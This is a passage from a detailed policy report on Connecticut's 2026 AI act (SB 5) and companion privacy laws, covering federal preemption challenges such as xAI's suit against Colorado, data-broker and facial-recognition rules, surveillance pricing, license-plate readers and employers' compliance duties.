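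The federal government does not appear to have targeted Connecticut so far. Trump's order names only Colorado's law, and the Justice Department has supported court challenges to laws in Colorado and Minnesota.

Funding pressure could limit enforcement of the act without a court ruling. For example, a federal agency might ask Connecticut to promise not to enforce the companion rules for the length of a three-year grant. The rules would remain law, and the state could enforce them again afterwards. If section 39 allows private suits, the promise might not stop a parent from suing a social media platform under that section. Connecticut could challenge the condition, since agencies generally need authority from Congress to attach one.

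### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

The Colorado case was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). It began as a private lawsuit. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued over Colorado's 2024 law, which would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Cooper and colleagues describe four claims:

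- **Free speech:** the law compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech.
- **Interstate commerce:** it regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states.
- **Vagueness:** key provisions were too unclear to follow.
- **Equal protection:** it treated people differently by race and other protected characteristics.

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, relying only on equal protection. It argued that companies could avoid liability for unintended disparities only by adjusting their models' outputs according to race or sex. It also objected to an exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. In the Justice Department (2026) announcement, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal.

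Colorado quickly agreed to a pause, and on April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung put the case on hold until the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement during the lawsuit. xAI has yet to file its request for one. Colorado will not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Bloomberg Government describes a general pause, but Cooper and colleagues describe the state's promise as protecting only xAI.

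Colorado's original law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that is narrower, relies largely on notices, and starts on January 1, 2027.

The lawsuit was probably not the main reason for the change. A work group that Polis convened proposed the new framework in March, before xAI sued, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Polis and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already criticized the original law. Squire Patton Boggs, however, attributes the replacement effort partly to federal pressure, and the case may have hurried legislators.

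The April order appears to be the latest ruling. It gives xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the replacement law to file its request. The Colorado Attorney General's Office says the state must adopt those rules before January 1, so xAI's deadline should fall by the end of January.

It is unclear whether the pause in enforcement covers Colorado's replacement law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as suspended, but the state seems to expect to enforce the replacement. A US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), reports that Weiser's department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

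No judge has decided whether the original law was constitutional, so the case sets no precedent against Connecticut. But it shows that a lawsuit can delay a state law without a ruling on any of the claims.

### Which of xAI's arguments would work against Connecticut

The equal protection argument depends most on the wording of Colorado's law. SB 5 does not require companies to prevent disparate impact, and it has no exemption for diversity. The closest provision is section 13, under which a court may consider an employer's bias testing. The Justice Department could argue that this encourages employers to adjust results by race. But liability for disparate impact comes from older federal and state employment law, so striking down section 13 would leave that liability in place.

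The free speech argument applies more easily to Connecticut's act, because many of its duties require companies to disclose information. xAI's challenge to a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data is a better guide than the Colorado case. A district judge refused to block the California law, and xAI appealed. In July 2026 California told the appeals court that transparency was "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

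Connecticut's disclosures should generally be easier to defend than California's. A company might reasonably treat its training data as a secret, but it has little reason to hide a plan's limit of, say, 60 messages a day from paying customers. Companies can also leave trade secrets out of the employment notices. The social media health warning is the disclosure most at risk, given the Colorado ruling against a similar one.

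Section 6 is also more open to legal challenge because it restricts what a chatbot may express to a teenager. An operator could argue that rules against flattery or romance regulate speech by its content. Connecticut could answer that the section targets a product's design and protects children. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

A Minnesota case could have tested some of these questions. On July 27, 2026, xAI sued over a state ban on technology that creates realistic nude images of people, five days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department supported its free speech claim, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according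 to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

The court said little about free speech, but its reasoning about delay matters for Connecticut. Lamont signed SB 5 on May 27, so an operator that sued in late December to stop the companion rules would have waited seven months.

xAI's argument about interstate commerce was that Colorado's law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Connecticut's companion rules cover only personal use within the state. The provenance rule is more vulnerable, since the maker of an image generator may find it impractical to mark files only for Connecticut. But a law is not invalid just because companies change their products nationwide to comply. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's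 ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the animals.

Some of SB 5's undefined terms, such as "excessively praising" a minor and "evidence-based methods" of detecting a crisis, are well suited to a vagueness claim. Courts usually tolerate more uncertainty in business rules with civil penalties than in criminal laws, but they are stricter when a vague rule restricts speech. The ban on excessive praise is therefore the easier of the two to attack.

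The administration's complaint about altering "truthful outputs" hardly applies to Connecticut's act, because Section 5 tries to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, which makes its output more truthful.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law that overrides state AI rules. The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4, 2026. It would block state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

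In return, leading AI companies would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

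In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In exchange, the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The effect on Connecticut would depend on a bill's definitions. The table gives the likely result if "AI development" has its ordinary meaning, and shows which duties fit the exceptions that Trump set for his advisers' bill:

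| Part of the act | Under a ban on state laws "related to AI development" | Exception in Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers' employees | Probably displaced | None |
| Provenance data | Probably displaced | None |
| AI companions, all users | Unclear, because the rules affect both design and operation | Child safety, at most for minors |
| AI companions, minors | Unclear, for the same reason | Child safety |
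| AI subscription notices | Probably spared | None |
| Employers' notices about automated tools | Probably spared | None |
| Vendors' duty to inform employers | Unclear | None |
| Mass-layoff disclosure | Probably spared | None |
| State agencies' use of AI | Probably spared | State procurement and use |
| Social media feeds | Probably spared | Child safety |

The bill Trump asked for would not automatically override a duty with no exception, because it would override only laws that conflict with his policy. An employer can answer the layoff question in one sentence, for example, so that duty is hard to call burdensome. The protections for frontier developers' employees also impose little burden, but they directly regulate the companies that Congress most wants to cover with national rules.

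Neither draft can carry over to the new Congress in January, so supporters would have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard. Trump could still veto a bill he considered too strict.

### One national rule or many state ones

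Trump's order and the Chamber of Commerce make much the same case. AI products cross state borders, and a company that has to follow 50 sets of rules spends money on compliance that it could spend on the product. Large companies can afford this more easily than start-ups. Crenshaw complains in the letter that Colorado's draft rules "diverge unnecessarily" from other federal and state frameworks, and that the state has published no estimate of their cost.

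Hiring software shows that the problem is real. Suppose a tool scores applicants in three states and a recruiter properly reviews every score. In Connecticut, the employer will have to name the tool before deciding. In Colorado, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation afterwards. In California, the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions probably don't apply, because a person makes the decision, based on the definitions in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). It is hard to see why an applicant's rights should vary so much by state.

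The argument about start-ups is weaker for Connecticut's rules on subscriptions and generated media, which cover only widely used systems. But the companion and hiring rules have no size threshold, so a two-person company could have to comply with them.

The states' main reply is that Congress has given them no federal rules to defer to. More states were regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to, according to CT Mirror's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Tong has blamed the federal government for leaving the work to the states, though he has also asked Congress for federal rules. States can also correct their mistakes quickly, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI law before anyone had to comply with it.

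Both sides can cite Lamont's record. In 2025 he complained about a "patchwork quilt" of state rules, repeating the industry's argument almost word for word, yet he signed SB 5 a year later. His own proposals in the act mostly concerned AI companions and children's social media feeds, where even Trump's order leaves room for state law. He could therefore sign the act and still prefer a national rule for the rest.

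The two sides come closest to agreeing on the need for a federal standard and disagree most about whether it should be a minimum or a maximum. If Congress set a minimum, companies would have one set of basic duties and Connecticut could keep its stricter rules. A maximum would give companies more certainty, but Connecticut residents would be worse off if the federal duties were weaker than the ones they replaced.

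## Other Connecticut technology laws that began on October 1, 2026

Lamont signed Senate Bill 4 (SB 4), a privacy law that is now Public Act 26-64, on May 27, 2026, the same day he signed SB 5. SB 4 covers data about faces, genes and locations, and requires data brokers (companies that sell information about people) to register with the state. A separate law restricts how police and other public agencies use automated license-plate readers. Much of SB 4 and all the main limits on plate readers took effect on October 1, alongside SB 5's first duties.

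SB 4 is easy to misread on its own, because two other laws replaced parts of it within eight days. House Bill 5222, which also replaced SB 5's subscription rule, rewrote the provisions on data brokers and facial recognition. House Bill 5563, mainly a criminal justice law, rewrote the limits on surveillance pricing, which means setting a customer's price from personal data. These are the current dates:

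| Rule | Public act with the current text | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Location data, deletion rights and genetic tests | 26-64 | October 1, 2026 |
| Facial recognition signs and policies | 26-100 | October 1, 2026 |
| License-plate readers | 26-14, amended by 26-76 | October 1, 2026 |
| Data broker registration | 26-64 and 26-100 | January 1, 2027 |
| Surveillance pricing | 26-130 | July 1, 2027 |
| No streaming ads louder than the program | 26-64, amended by 26-100 | July 1, 2027 |
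| Brokers' duty to act on central deletion requests | 26-100 | October 1, 2028 |

Connecticut's surveillance pricing provisions take effect on July 1, 2027, under House Bill 5563, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Various Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Proposals* (2026). SB 4 had set the date at October 1, 2026, and House Bill 5222 had moved it to February 1, 2027. The Connecticut Attorney General's September release used the SB 4 date, listing surveillance pricing among the rights that would begin on October 1. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*, a guide to all three bills published before Lamont had signed the last two, still gives the February date.

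### Who must follow the Connecticut Data Privacy Act

Several parts of SB 4 amend the Connecticut Data Privacy Act (CTDPA), the state's general law on personal data. Amendments from 2025 had already widened that law from July 1, 2026. It now covers a company that does business in Connecticut or aims its products at residents, if the company does any of the following:

- handles the personal data of at least 35,000 residents, not counting data it uses only to complete a payment;
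- handles any sensitive data, with the same exception for payments;
- offers personal data for sale.

The first threshold used to be 100,000 residents, and the other two have no minimum. Sensitive data includes health conditions, sexual orientation, precise location and biometric data, such as a faceprint that identifies someone. A corner shop that scans faces at the door therefore falls under the CTDPA no matter how few customers it has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* points out that a "sale" includes exchanging data for anything valuable, which could bring in many small businesses that use targeted advertising.

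The CTDPA exempts government bodies, nonprofits, colleges and health care providers that follow the federal health privacy law. Financial companies lost their blanket exemption in 2025. For them, the CTDPA now exempts only the data that federal financial privacy law covers, although most banks and insurers have their own exemptions.

The CTDPA already regulates automated profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026), consumers can opt out of profiling that contributes to an automated decision about credit, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment or health care. After such a decision, they can question the result, learn the reason for it and see the data behind it, if feasible. Carmody's *Top Operational Impacts for Connecticut Businesses* adds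 that consumer-facing companies using such tools must make public disclosures and assess possible harm.

If a landlord's screening software rejects a tenant because of an eviction that happened to someone with the same name, the tenant can ask for the reason, correct the record and have the landlord reconsider. The right to have a decision reconsidered applies only to housing. A borrower turned down by a lender's software could ask why, but could not use the profiling rules to demand a new decision.

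Job applicants get much less from the law because its definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context, even though it lists employment opportunities among the decisions it covers. A separate provision exempts data from job applications. Legislators also removed from SB 5 a requirement to give rejected job applicants the kind of explanation that a rejected tenant can demand under this law.

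### Location data, deletion and data brokers

Since October 1, no company covered by the CTDPA may sell a resident's precise location data, meaning data that places a person within 1,750 feet. Companies could previously sell this data with the person's consent, but the new ban has no consent exception. A weather app can still send a user's location to a contractor that produces the forecast, because that is not a sale, but it cannot trade the location to an advertising network.

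The ban does not stop a company from transferring location data in a merger or bankruptcy, and the CTDPA's definition of a sale also excludes such transfers.

SB 4 also widened residents' right to have a company delete data. The right used to cover only personal data, which under the CTDPA excludes publicly available information. It now also covers public information that a company offers for sale. Residents can now make a people-search website delete a profile it compiled from public records, along with any inferences it drew from them.

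Asking each company separately takes time, and people often don't know which companies have their data. The registry is meant to solve both problems. From January 1, 2027, a data broker must register with the Department of Consumer Protection before it sells or licenses identifying information about consumers in the state, such as names, addresses or birth dates. Registration costs $2,500 a year, and the department will publish what each broker says about itself, including whether it collects data on minors.

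Each registration expires on December 31 of the year in which the department issues it, so a broker that registers in December 2026 to be ready for January would apparently have to renew and pay again almost immediately. The department could avoid this by issuing the first registrations on January 1.

By July 1, 2028, the department must set up a system that lets residents send one free deletion request to every registered broker, or to all but a few. Starting October 1, 2028, brokers must check the system at least every 45 days, and they must keep deleting any new data they acquire about anyone who has made a request. If the state can't verify that a request is genuine, brokers may keep the data but must treat the request as an instruction to stop selling it.

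The Future of Privacy Forum identifies two uncertainties in these rules. Connecticut exempts a business that has a contract or a "similar" relationship with the consumer, but it is unclear whether that includes someone who once browsed the business's website. Most states' broker laws clearly exempt companies that collect data directly from their own customers. A Connecticut broker must also delete all the personal data it has about someone, a wider category than the identifying information that makes a company a broker.

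House Bill 5222 set the penalty for data brokers at up to $200 a day for each violation and each consumer, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). A broker that ignored 1,000 verified requests for 30 days could owe up to $6 million. The business association CBIA, in *Privacy Law Expansion Has Major Business Implications*, credits the final bill with "less punitive penalties" for inadvertent lapses, but that description does not fit the broker rules well. The Commissioner of Consumer Protection imposes these penalties after a hearing, without a lawsuit by Attorney General Tong.

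### Facial recognition in stores

A company normally needs consent to collect biometric data. The CTDPA makes an exception for preventing theft, fraud and other security problems, which stores can rely on to scan the face of everyone who enters. The new rule keeps this exception but adds two conditions.

First, the company may compare faces only with a database that it alone maintains. A supermarket can keep its own list of people it has caught stealing, but it can't check customers against a list that several retailers share. It is less clear whether a security contractor can host the list, because the contractor would be helping to maintain it.

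Second, the company must put a legible sign at every entrance except those for employees only. The sign must include a link or QR code to the company's facial recognition policy, which must give contact details for Tong's office. Neither condition applies to a customer who has agreed to facial recognition in a commercial transaction, for example to pay by face. A store with such a payment system would still need the signs, because a camera at the door also captures people who haven't agreed.

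The rule does not set an accuracy standard or require an employee to check a match before confronting someone. The policy "may" describe how security staff deal with customers, but it does not have to. A shopper whom the software mistakes for a thief will at least know which technology the store used and where to complain.

### Surveillance pricing from July 2027

From July 1, 2027, retailers that sell goods, and services that deliver food for restaurants and grocers, may not use data collected through technology such as cameras or device tracking to set a customized price for a person or group. The ban applies equally to in-person and app transactions. The heading in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research analysis describes it as covering in-person transactions, but the enacted text has no such limit.

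Other businesses may still use personal data to raise prices, but if they advertise such a price online, they must label it "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" and tell customers about their rights under the CTDPA. A hotel could therefore use a guest's data to charge more if it disclosed the increase, but a shoe shop could not. The rule exempts insurers and lending decisions based on credit reports or other factors that federal credit law permits.

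Discounts are the main weakness. A retailer may use personal data to offer a lower price to keep a customer, win one back, attract a new one or sell an additional product. Suppose a store's regular price for a jar of coffee is $10. It can't charge $11 to a customer whose history suggests they never compare prices, but it could send a $9 offer to nearly everyone else, so that customer would still pay more because of their data.

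The law limits this tactic by requiring that the store has regularly advertised the regular price for "a reasonably substantial period of time". A store could not invent a $12 price on Monday to make $11 look like a discount on Tuesday. The law also requires retailers to publicly post discounts and their terms, but that duty appears only in the paragraph on loyalty programs, group discounts and offers open to anyone. It probably does not cover a private offer to win back one customer, although the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that it applies to every discount.

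Connecticut is the second state to restrict surveillance pricing, after Maryland, whose law covers only food retailers and delivery services. EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) describes Connecticut's law as better than Maryland's in scope and enforcement. Consumer Reports' *statement on the signing of Connecticut’s surveillance pricing bill into law* also describes it as better than Maryland's, though with reservations. Only the Attorney General can enforce Connecticut's law.

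### Genetic samples and results

Companies that sell DNA tests directly to consumers must now treat the sample and the results as the customer's property. Before collecting any genetic data, they must explain how they will use it, name everyone who may see the results and get the customer's express consent. They need separate consent to transfer the data to anyone other than a vendor, use it for a new purpose or keep the sample after the test. Customers can have their data deleted and their samples destroyed.

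Even with a customer's consent, a company may not give the customer's genetic data to their employer, to health, life or long-term care insurers, or to anyone it should know wants the data for marketing.

The genetic rules have no exception for bankruptcy, unlike the ban on selling location data. A DNA testing company that went bankrupt would apparently need each Connecticut customer's consent before transferring their data to a buyer, unless a bankruptcy court ruled that federal law overrode the requirement.

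Only the Attorney General can enforce the companies' duties. But the ban on private lawsuits covers violations of section 19, and the property right is in section 18, so a customer whose sample a company kept without permission might be able to sue for interference with property.

### License-plate readers

Automated license-plate readers are cameras that photograph passing vehicles and turn their plates into searchable records. The company Flock Safety supplies them to many police departments. According to Police1, a CT Insider investigation found that Connecticut departments had shared Flock data with a national network, where out-of-state agencies searched it thousands of times for reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration". The Connecticut General Assembly responded with limits in a broader law, *An Act Concerning Democracy and Government Accountability* (2026). Lamont signed it on May 4,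 according to Flock Safety's *What Does Connecticut SB397 Mean for ALPR Use Across the State* (2026).

*Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026), written for the legislature, describes the rules for license plate readers. Police may compare plates with lists of wanted or missing people and vehicles. An officer may also enter a particular plate to find a person with an outstanding warrant, a missing or endangered person, or a stolen vehicle, or to support an active criminal investigation based on reasonable suspicion. The agency must record the reason for the search and any case number. Other public agencies may use the readers for narrower purposes, such as parking enforcement, traffic analysis and vehicle taxes.

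Agencies must generally delete the data within 21 days. They can keep it longer as evidence in an active case, with a supervisor's approval, or under a warrant or court order. They can keep vehicle tax enforcement data for up to 90 days.

Sharing depends on who asks:

- **Another Connecticut public agency** can receive data for a documented, specific request.
- **State and local police in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island** must first promise in writing not to use it for immigration enforcement or to investigate reproductive or gender-affirming care that is legal in Connecticut.
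- **Other police forces, including federal agencies**, need a warrant from a judge, unless they are checking a possible match with the federal terrorist screening database.

A detective in Boston could therefore get a plate record with a written promise, while one in Philadelphia would need a warrant. If Connecticut police suspect that an outside agency has misused data, they must tell the state's police standards council. If the council confirms the misuse, it must cut off the agency's access statewide.

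A written promise is a weak safeguard when the agency receiving the data has reason to break it, and misuse may be hard to detect from Connecticut. But the law's remedies are stronger than those in most of SB 5. People whose data an agency misuses can sue for a court order, and the Attorney General can seek damages and up to $2,500 per violation from a vendor. The law does not cover a business that runs plate readers in its own parking lot without a government contract.

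### An example: a grocery chain with three systems

Suppose a grocery chain has 30 stores in Connecticut and an app with 200,000 users in the state. It scans faces at the door to spot known shoplifters, adjusts prices in the app and uses software to rank job applicants' résumés. The CTDPA covers the chain because of both the number of customers it has and its face scans.

| Practice | Governing law | From |
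|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition at the door | CTDPA, as amended by Public Act 26-100 | October 1, 2026 |
| Personalized prices in the app | Public Act 26-130 | July 1, 2027 |
| Résumé ranking: no defense to a discrimination complaint | SB 5, section 13 | October 1, 2026 |
| Résumé ranking: notice to applicants | SB 5, section 10 | October 1, 2027 |

The chain should already have signs at its public entrances and a facial recognition policy online. It must also have stopped checking faces against any list it shares with other retailers.

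Until July 2027, a grocery chain can charge app users different prices based on their shopping history. Customers cannot use the CTDPA's right to opt out of profiling to avoid this, because food prices are not on the list of significant decisions. But they can ask for the inferences the chain has drawn about them, which might show that it has classed them as people who rarely look for bargains. From July, the chain will have to stop raising prices for individual customers, even if it labels those prices.

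Only SB 5 applies to the résumé tool. Someone who shops at the chain and also applies for a job there can see what it has inferred about their shopping, but not the score that kept them from getting an interview.

### Where these laws meet SB 5

SB 5 and the newer privacy rules both use the CTDPA's definition of personal data, "any information that is linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable individual. Because the definition refers to individuals, not consumers, a job applicant's résumé is personal data even though the applicant has no CTDPA rights over it.

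SB 4 changed that definition so that personal data that comes from combining private and public information does not count as publicly available. Publicly available information is not personal data, so an employer might argue that SB 5 does not cover a tool that ranks people only by their public posts. The grocery chain could not use this argument if its tool added applicants' public posts to their résumés.

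Under the CTDPA, both evidence of bias testing and a lack of such evidence are relevant to a claim that a company used consumers' data to discriminate. SB 5's employment rule lists almost the same factors but mentions only evidence of testing. A lender that never tested its software would therefore have a clearer problem than an employer that never tested its hiring tool.

The CTDPA bars companies from selling the data of users aged 13 to 17, or using it for targeted advertising, if they know the user's age or willfully disregard it. SB 5's companion rules have a lower threshold and apply as soon as an operator has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. An operator could therefore have to block romantic conversations with a user before it clearly had to stop selling that user's data.

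AI companion operators also handle sensitive data whenever a user's messages reveal a mental health condition, so even very small operators are likely to fall under the CTDPA. If a user asks an operator to delete all their data after receiving a crisis referral, the operator can probably keep a record of the referral, because the CTDPA does not stop companies from complying with other laws and SB 5 requires the operator to respond differently the next time.

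House Bill 5222 amended both laws. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, it replaced SB 5's pilot program for independent checks on AI models with a substantially similar one. Connecticut law therefore still provides for a pilot despite the repeal of section 33, now under Public Act 26-100.

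## Which businesses are covered and how they prepare

SB 5 has no general size threshold, so a company cannot rule itself out just because it is small. Each duty has its own test, which may be based on employees, monthly users, computing power or revenue. Several duties have no size test.

| Duty | Who must comply | Size test | Link to Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure with a mass-layoff notice | Employers that send a federal WARN notice | 100 or more full-time workers, and a large enough closing or layoff | Notice goes to the state Labor Department |
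| No defense to a discrimination complaint | Employers | None in the act | State discrimination law applies |
| Employment-tool notices | Employers that use a tool, and vendors that must inform them | None | Doing business in the state |
| Subscription notices (now in Public Act 26-100) | Makers that sell generative AI systems to consumers by subscription | More than one million monthly users | Sale to a Connecticut consumer |
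| Provenance data | Makers of public image, audio or video generators | More than one million monthly users | Open to Connecticut residents |
| Whistleblower protections | Frontier developers | More than 10^26 computing operations | Doing business in the state |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Large frontier developers | The same, plus more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | Doing business in the state |
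| AI companion rules | Operators | None | Personal use within the state |
| Social media rules | Platforms that recommend or rank users' posts | None | Users in the state |
| Rules on state agencies' AI | Businesses that act for an agency | None | Work for a Connecticut agency |

As the business association CBIA warned in May, the employment sections affect every industry. They exempt no trade and set no minimum number of employees, but most businesses will encounter the act only when they hire, promote, discipline or lay off staff. A manufacturer with no AI products has no other duties, even if it employs 20,000 people. Any company with a companion app, including a two-person one, must write and publish a crisis protocol.

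CBIA also worries that the companion rules could apply to ordinary customer service chatbots. The act's exclusion for customer service makes that unlikely for a help-desk tool, but the rules are more likely to apply to a chatbot that remembers customers and will discuss any topic.

### What "doing business in the state" means

The Connecticut General Assembly limited the frontier developer and employment-tool duties to those "doing business in the state", but did not define the phrase. An office in Stamford, an employee who works from home in New Haven, and regular sales to Connecticut customers should each count as doing business there. A California software vendor that licenses a screening tool to a Hartford employer therefore qualifies.

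It is unclear whether the notice rules cover an employer whose only contact with Connecticut is a job application. Law and the Workplace reads them as covering any employer that accepts applications from Connecticut residents. Suppose a Boston architecture firm with no clients or staff in Connecticut advertises a job in its Boston office, and someone from New Haven applies. The rules apply only if the firm does business in Connecticut and deploys its hiring tool there, and receiving one application hardly seems to satisfy either condition.

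Section 10 protects an "applicant for employment in the state", which could mean an applicant who is in Connecticut or an applicant for a job there. The definition of a substantial factor refers to "an individual in the state", which supports the first reading and favors the New Haven applicant. But the CTDPA expressly covers companies that aim their products at residents as well as those that do business in Connecticut, and SB 5's employment sections have no similar language, so the Boston firm probably owes no notice.

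Its position would be much weaker if it also designed buildings for Connecticut clients, or if the new employee could work from New Haven. An employer that already has a Connecticut notice can avoid the question by giving that notice to every applicant.

The companion and social media rules depend on where the users are, so a company with no office, staff or advertising in Connecticut can still have duties under them. To enforce those duties, Attorney General William Tong would need a court with jurisdiction over the company. An operator that charges Connecticut users every month would struggle to dispute jurisdiction, while one with a free app and only a few users in the state might have grounds to do so.

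### Three companies and their duties

The table applies these tests to three hypothetical companies.

| Company | Since October 1, 2026 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-person Hartford company that screens applicants with software it bought | Cannot use the software as a defense to a discrimination complaint | October 1, 2027: notices to applicants |
| A four-person Texas start-up that sells a companion app to 9,000 users, 120 of them in Connecticut | No duties under SB 5 | January 1, 2027: all the companion rules |
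| A national insurer that plans to cut 220 of 600 jobs at its Hartford site and scores employees with software to help choose whom to dismiss | Must tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI; cannot use the software as a defense | October 1, 2027: notices to employees and applicants |

The Hartford company has 30 employees, too few for the federal WARN Act to apply, so it would not have to tell the Labor Department if it replaced ten of them with AI. It must still give applicants the same notice that a company with 30,000 employees must give.

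About 1.3% of the start-up's users are in Connecticut, but the act has no exception for companies with a small presence in the state. The start-up could block people in Connecticut, but California and New York also have rules on AI companions. As of early December, it has less than four weeks to finish its crisis protocol, post it online and put its protections for minors in place.

The start-up does not have to add provenance data to pictures its companion makes, because it has far fewer than a million monthly users. That could change quickly if the app became popular. Section 15 has no grace period for a generator that crosses the threshold, and it does not specify whether one unusually busy month is enough. A fast-growing company should therefore start adding the data before it reaches a million monthly users.

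The insurer has to answer the question about AI because cutting 220 of 600 jobs, or 36.7% of the site's workforce, requires a WARN notice. Layoffs at its offices in other states do not count toward the Hartford total, and the insurer sends notices of them to those states.

The insurer also needs to check its answer against what it has told investors. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced job cuts, told Giella that companies now citing AI are tying it "to long-term plans for how the work gets done". If the insurer described such a plan on an earnings call and then answered no in Connecticut, it would have trouble explaining the difference.

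Its scoring software creates another problem from October 2027. Before the insurer decides whom to dismiss, it will have to give each affected employee a written notice that states the nature of the decision. A notice that mentions layoffs would reveal the plan early. The insurer could instead tell all employees in advance that it uses the software in decisions about promotion, discipline and dismissal. The act does not rule out such a standing notice, but if Tong asked how employees knew about the software, an old notice that nobody remembers would be weak evidence.

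### What the act requires and what is only prudent

Most of the published advice is for employers, and much of it goes beyond what the act requires. Holland & Knight points out that the act imposes no internal governance duties on employers.

| Step | What the act requires | What is only prudent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of tools | Nothing | List each tool and how staff use it |
| Vendor contracts | Clear, binding terms if the vendor takes over notice duties | Deadlines for information, warnings of changes, access to test results |
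| Notices | Written notice before each covered decision from October 1, 2027 | Draft early and keep dated copies |
| Anti-bias testing | Nothing | Test regularly and record the response |
| Human review | Nothing | Have a person decide and write down the reason |
| Layoffs | An answer about AI with each WARN notice | Ask the question during planning and record the reasoning |

Nixon Peabody advises employers to list the tools they use in employment decisions and check each one against the act's definition. According to Law and the Workplace, a tool's label will matter less than how people use it, so an employer should ask its staff how they use each one. Purchasing records might show a résumé-screening product but not that a manager pastes performance reviews into a general chatbot to decide whom to promote. The list should also cover software for pay and workforce planning, which employers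 may not think of as making decisions about people.

**Vendor contracts.** Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law* stresses that if a vendor takes over the notices, the contract must state this explicitly. A promise to "comply with all applicable laws" would not be enough.

An employer that keeps the notice duties still needs a contract that requires the vendor to supply the necessary information. The act does not let the employer sue a vendor that fails to supply it, and does not excuse an employer whose vendor was late. A contract can give the employer the right to sue and set a firm deadline for the information, such as July 1, 2027. It should also require the vendor to report changes in the data the tool uses, since a change could make the notice wrong.

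The 30-person Hartford company may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large vendor, but it can ask for the information in writing before it renews and choose another product if the vendor won't provide it.

**Notices.** An employer can draft most of a notice now, because the act lists what it must contain. CBIA's *New AI Law Creates Employer Compliance Obligations* (2026), an article by two lawyers at Robinson+Cole, suggests future regulations may clarify when employers must make the disclosures. But Sections 7 to 12 of the act do not direct any agency to write them, so waiting would be a mistake.

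A company that leaves out a trade secret must give the reason, and the law firm Fisher Phillips advises also identifying what is being withheld. The Act does not clearly require that, but it is sensible because an applicant can't judge the reason without knowing roughly what is missing.

**Anti-bias testing.** Because tests can count in a discrimination case, Nixon Peabody advises employers to record their methods, results and any corrections. Robinson+Cole recommends regular checks.

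A small employer may have too few applicants to learn much from its own results. Suppose 150 people apply to the Hartford company in a year, 12 of them over 60. The software passes three of the 12 (25%) and 50 of the other 138 (36%). At the younger applicants' rate, about four of the 12 would have passed, a difference of one person. The company would learn more from a vendor's test across many customers, if those customers use the tool for similar jobs. Law and the Workplace also suggests choosing products the developer has tested.

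**Human review.** Brody and Chiota write in *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* that employers may keep using AI with "meaningful human accountability". Michael Goldfarb, the employment lawyer Giella interviewed, considers human review crucial, especially in a firing. The act requires neither, but an employer can't defend a discrimination complaint by blaming the software, so someone needs to be able to explain the decision.

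Employers should address the question about AI in the first layoff plan, when managers are writing down why they want to cut jobs. By the time an employer sends its WARN notice, the people who know the reasons may have left. The Connecticut Department of Labor asks for a signed letter from an authorized representative, who should have a written basis for the answer. A short record for each group of jobs would be enough if it states what work is ending, what will replace it and whether new technology made the cut possible.

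### How many Connecticut employers are ready

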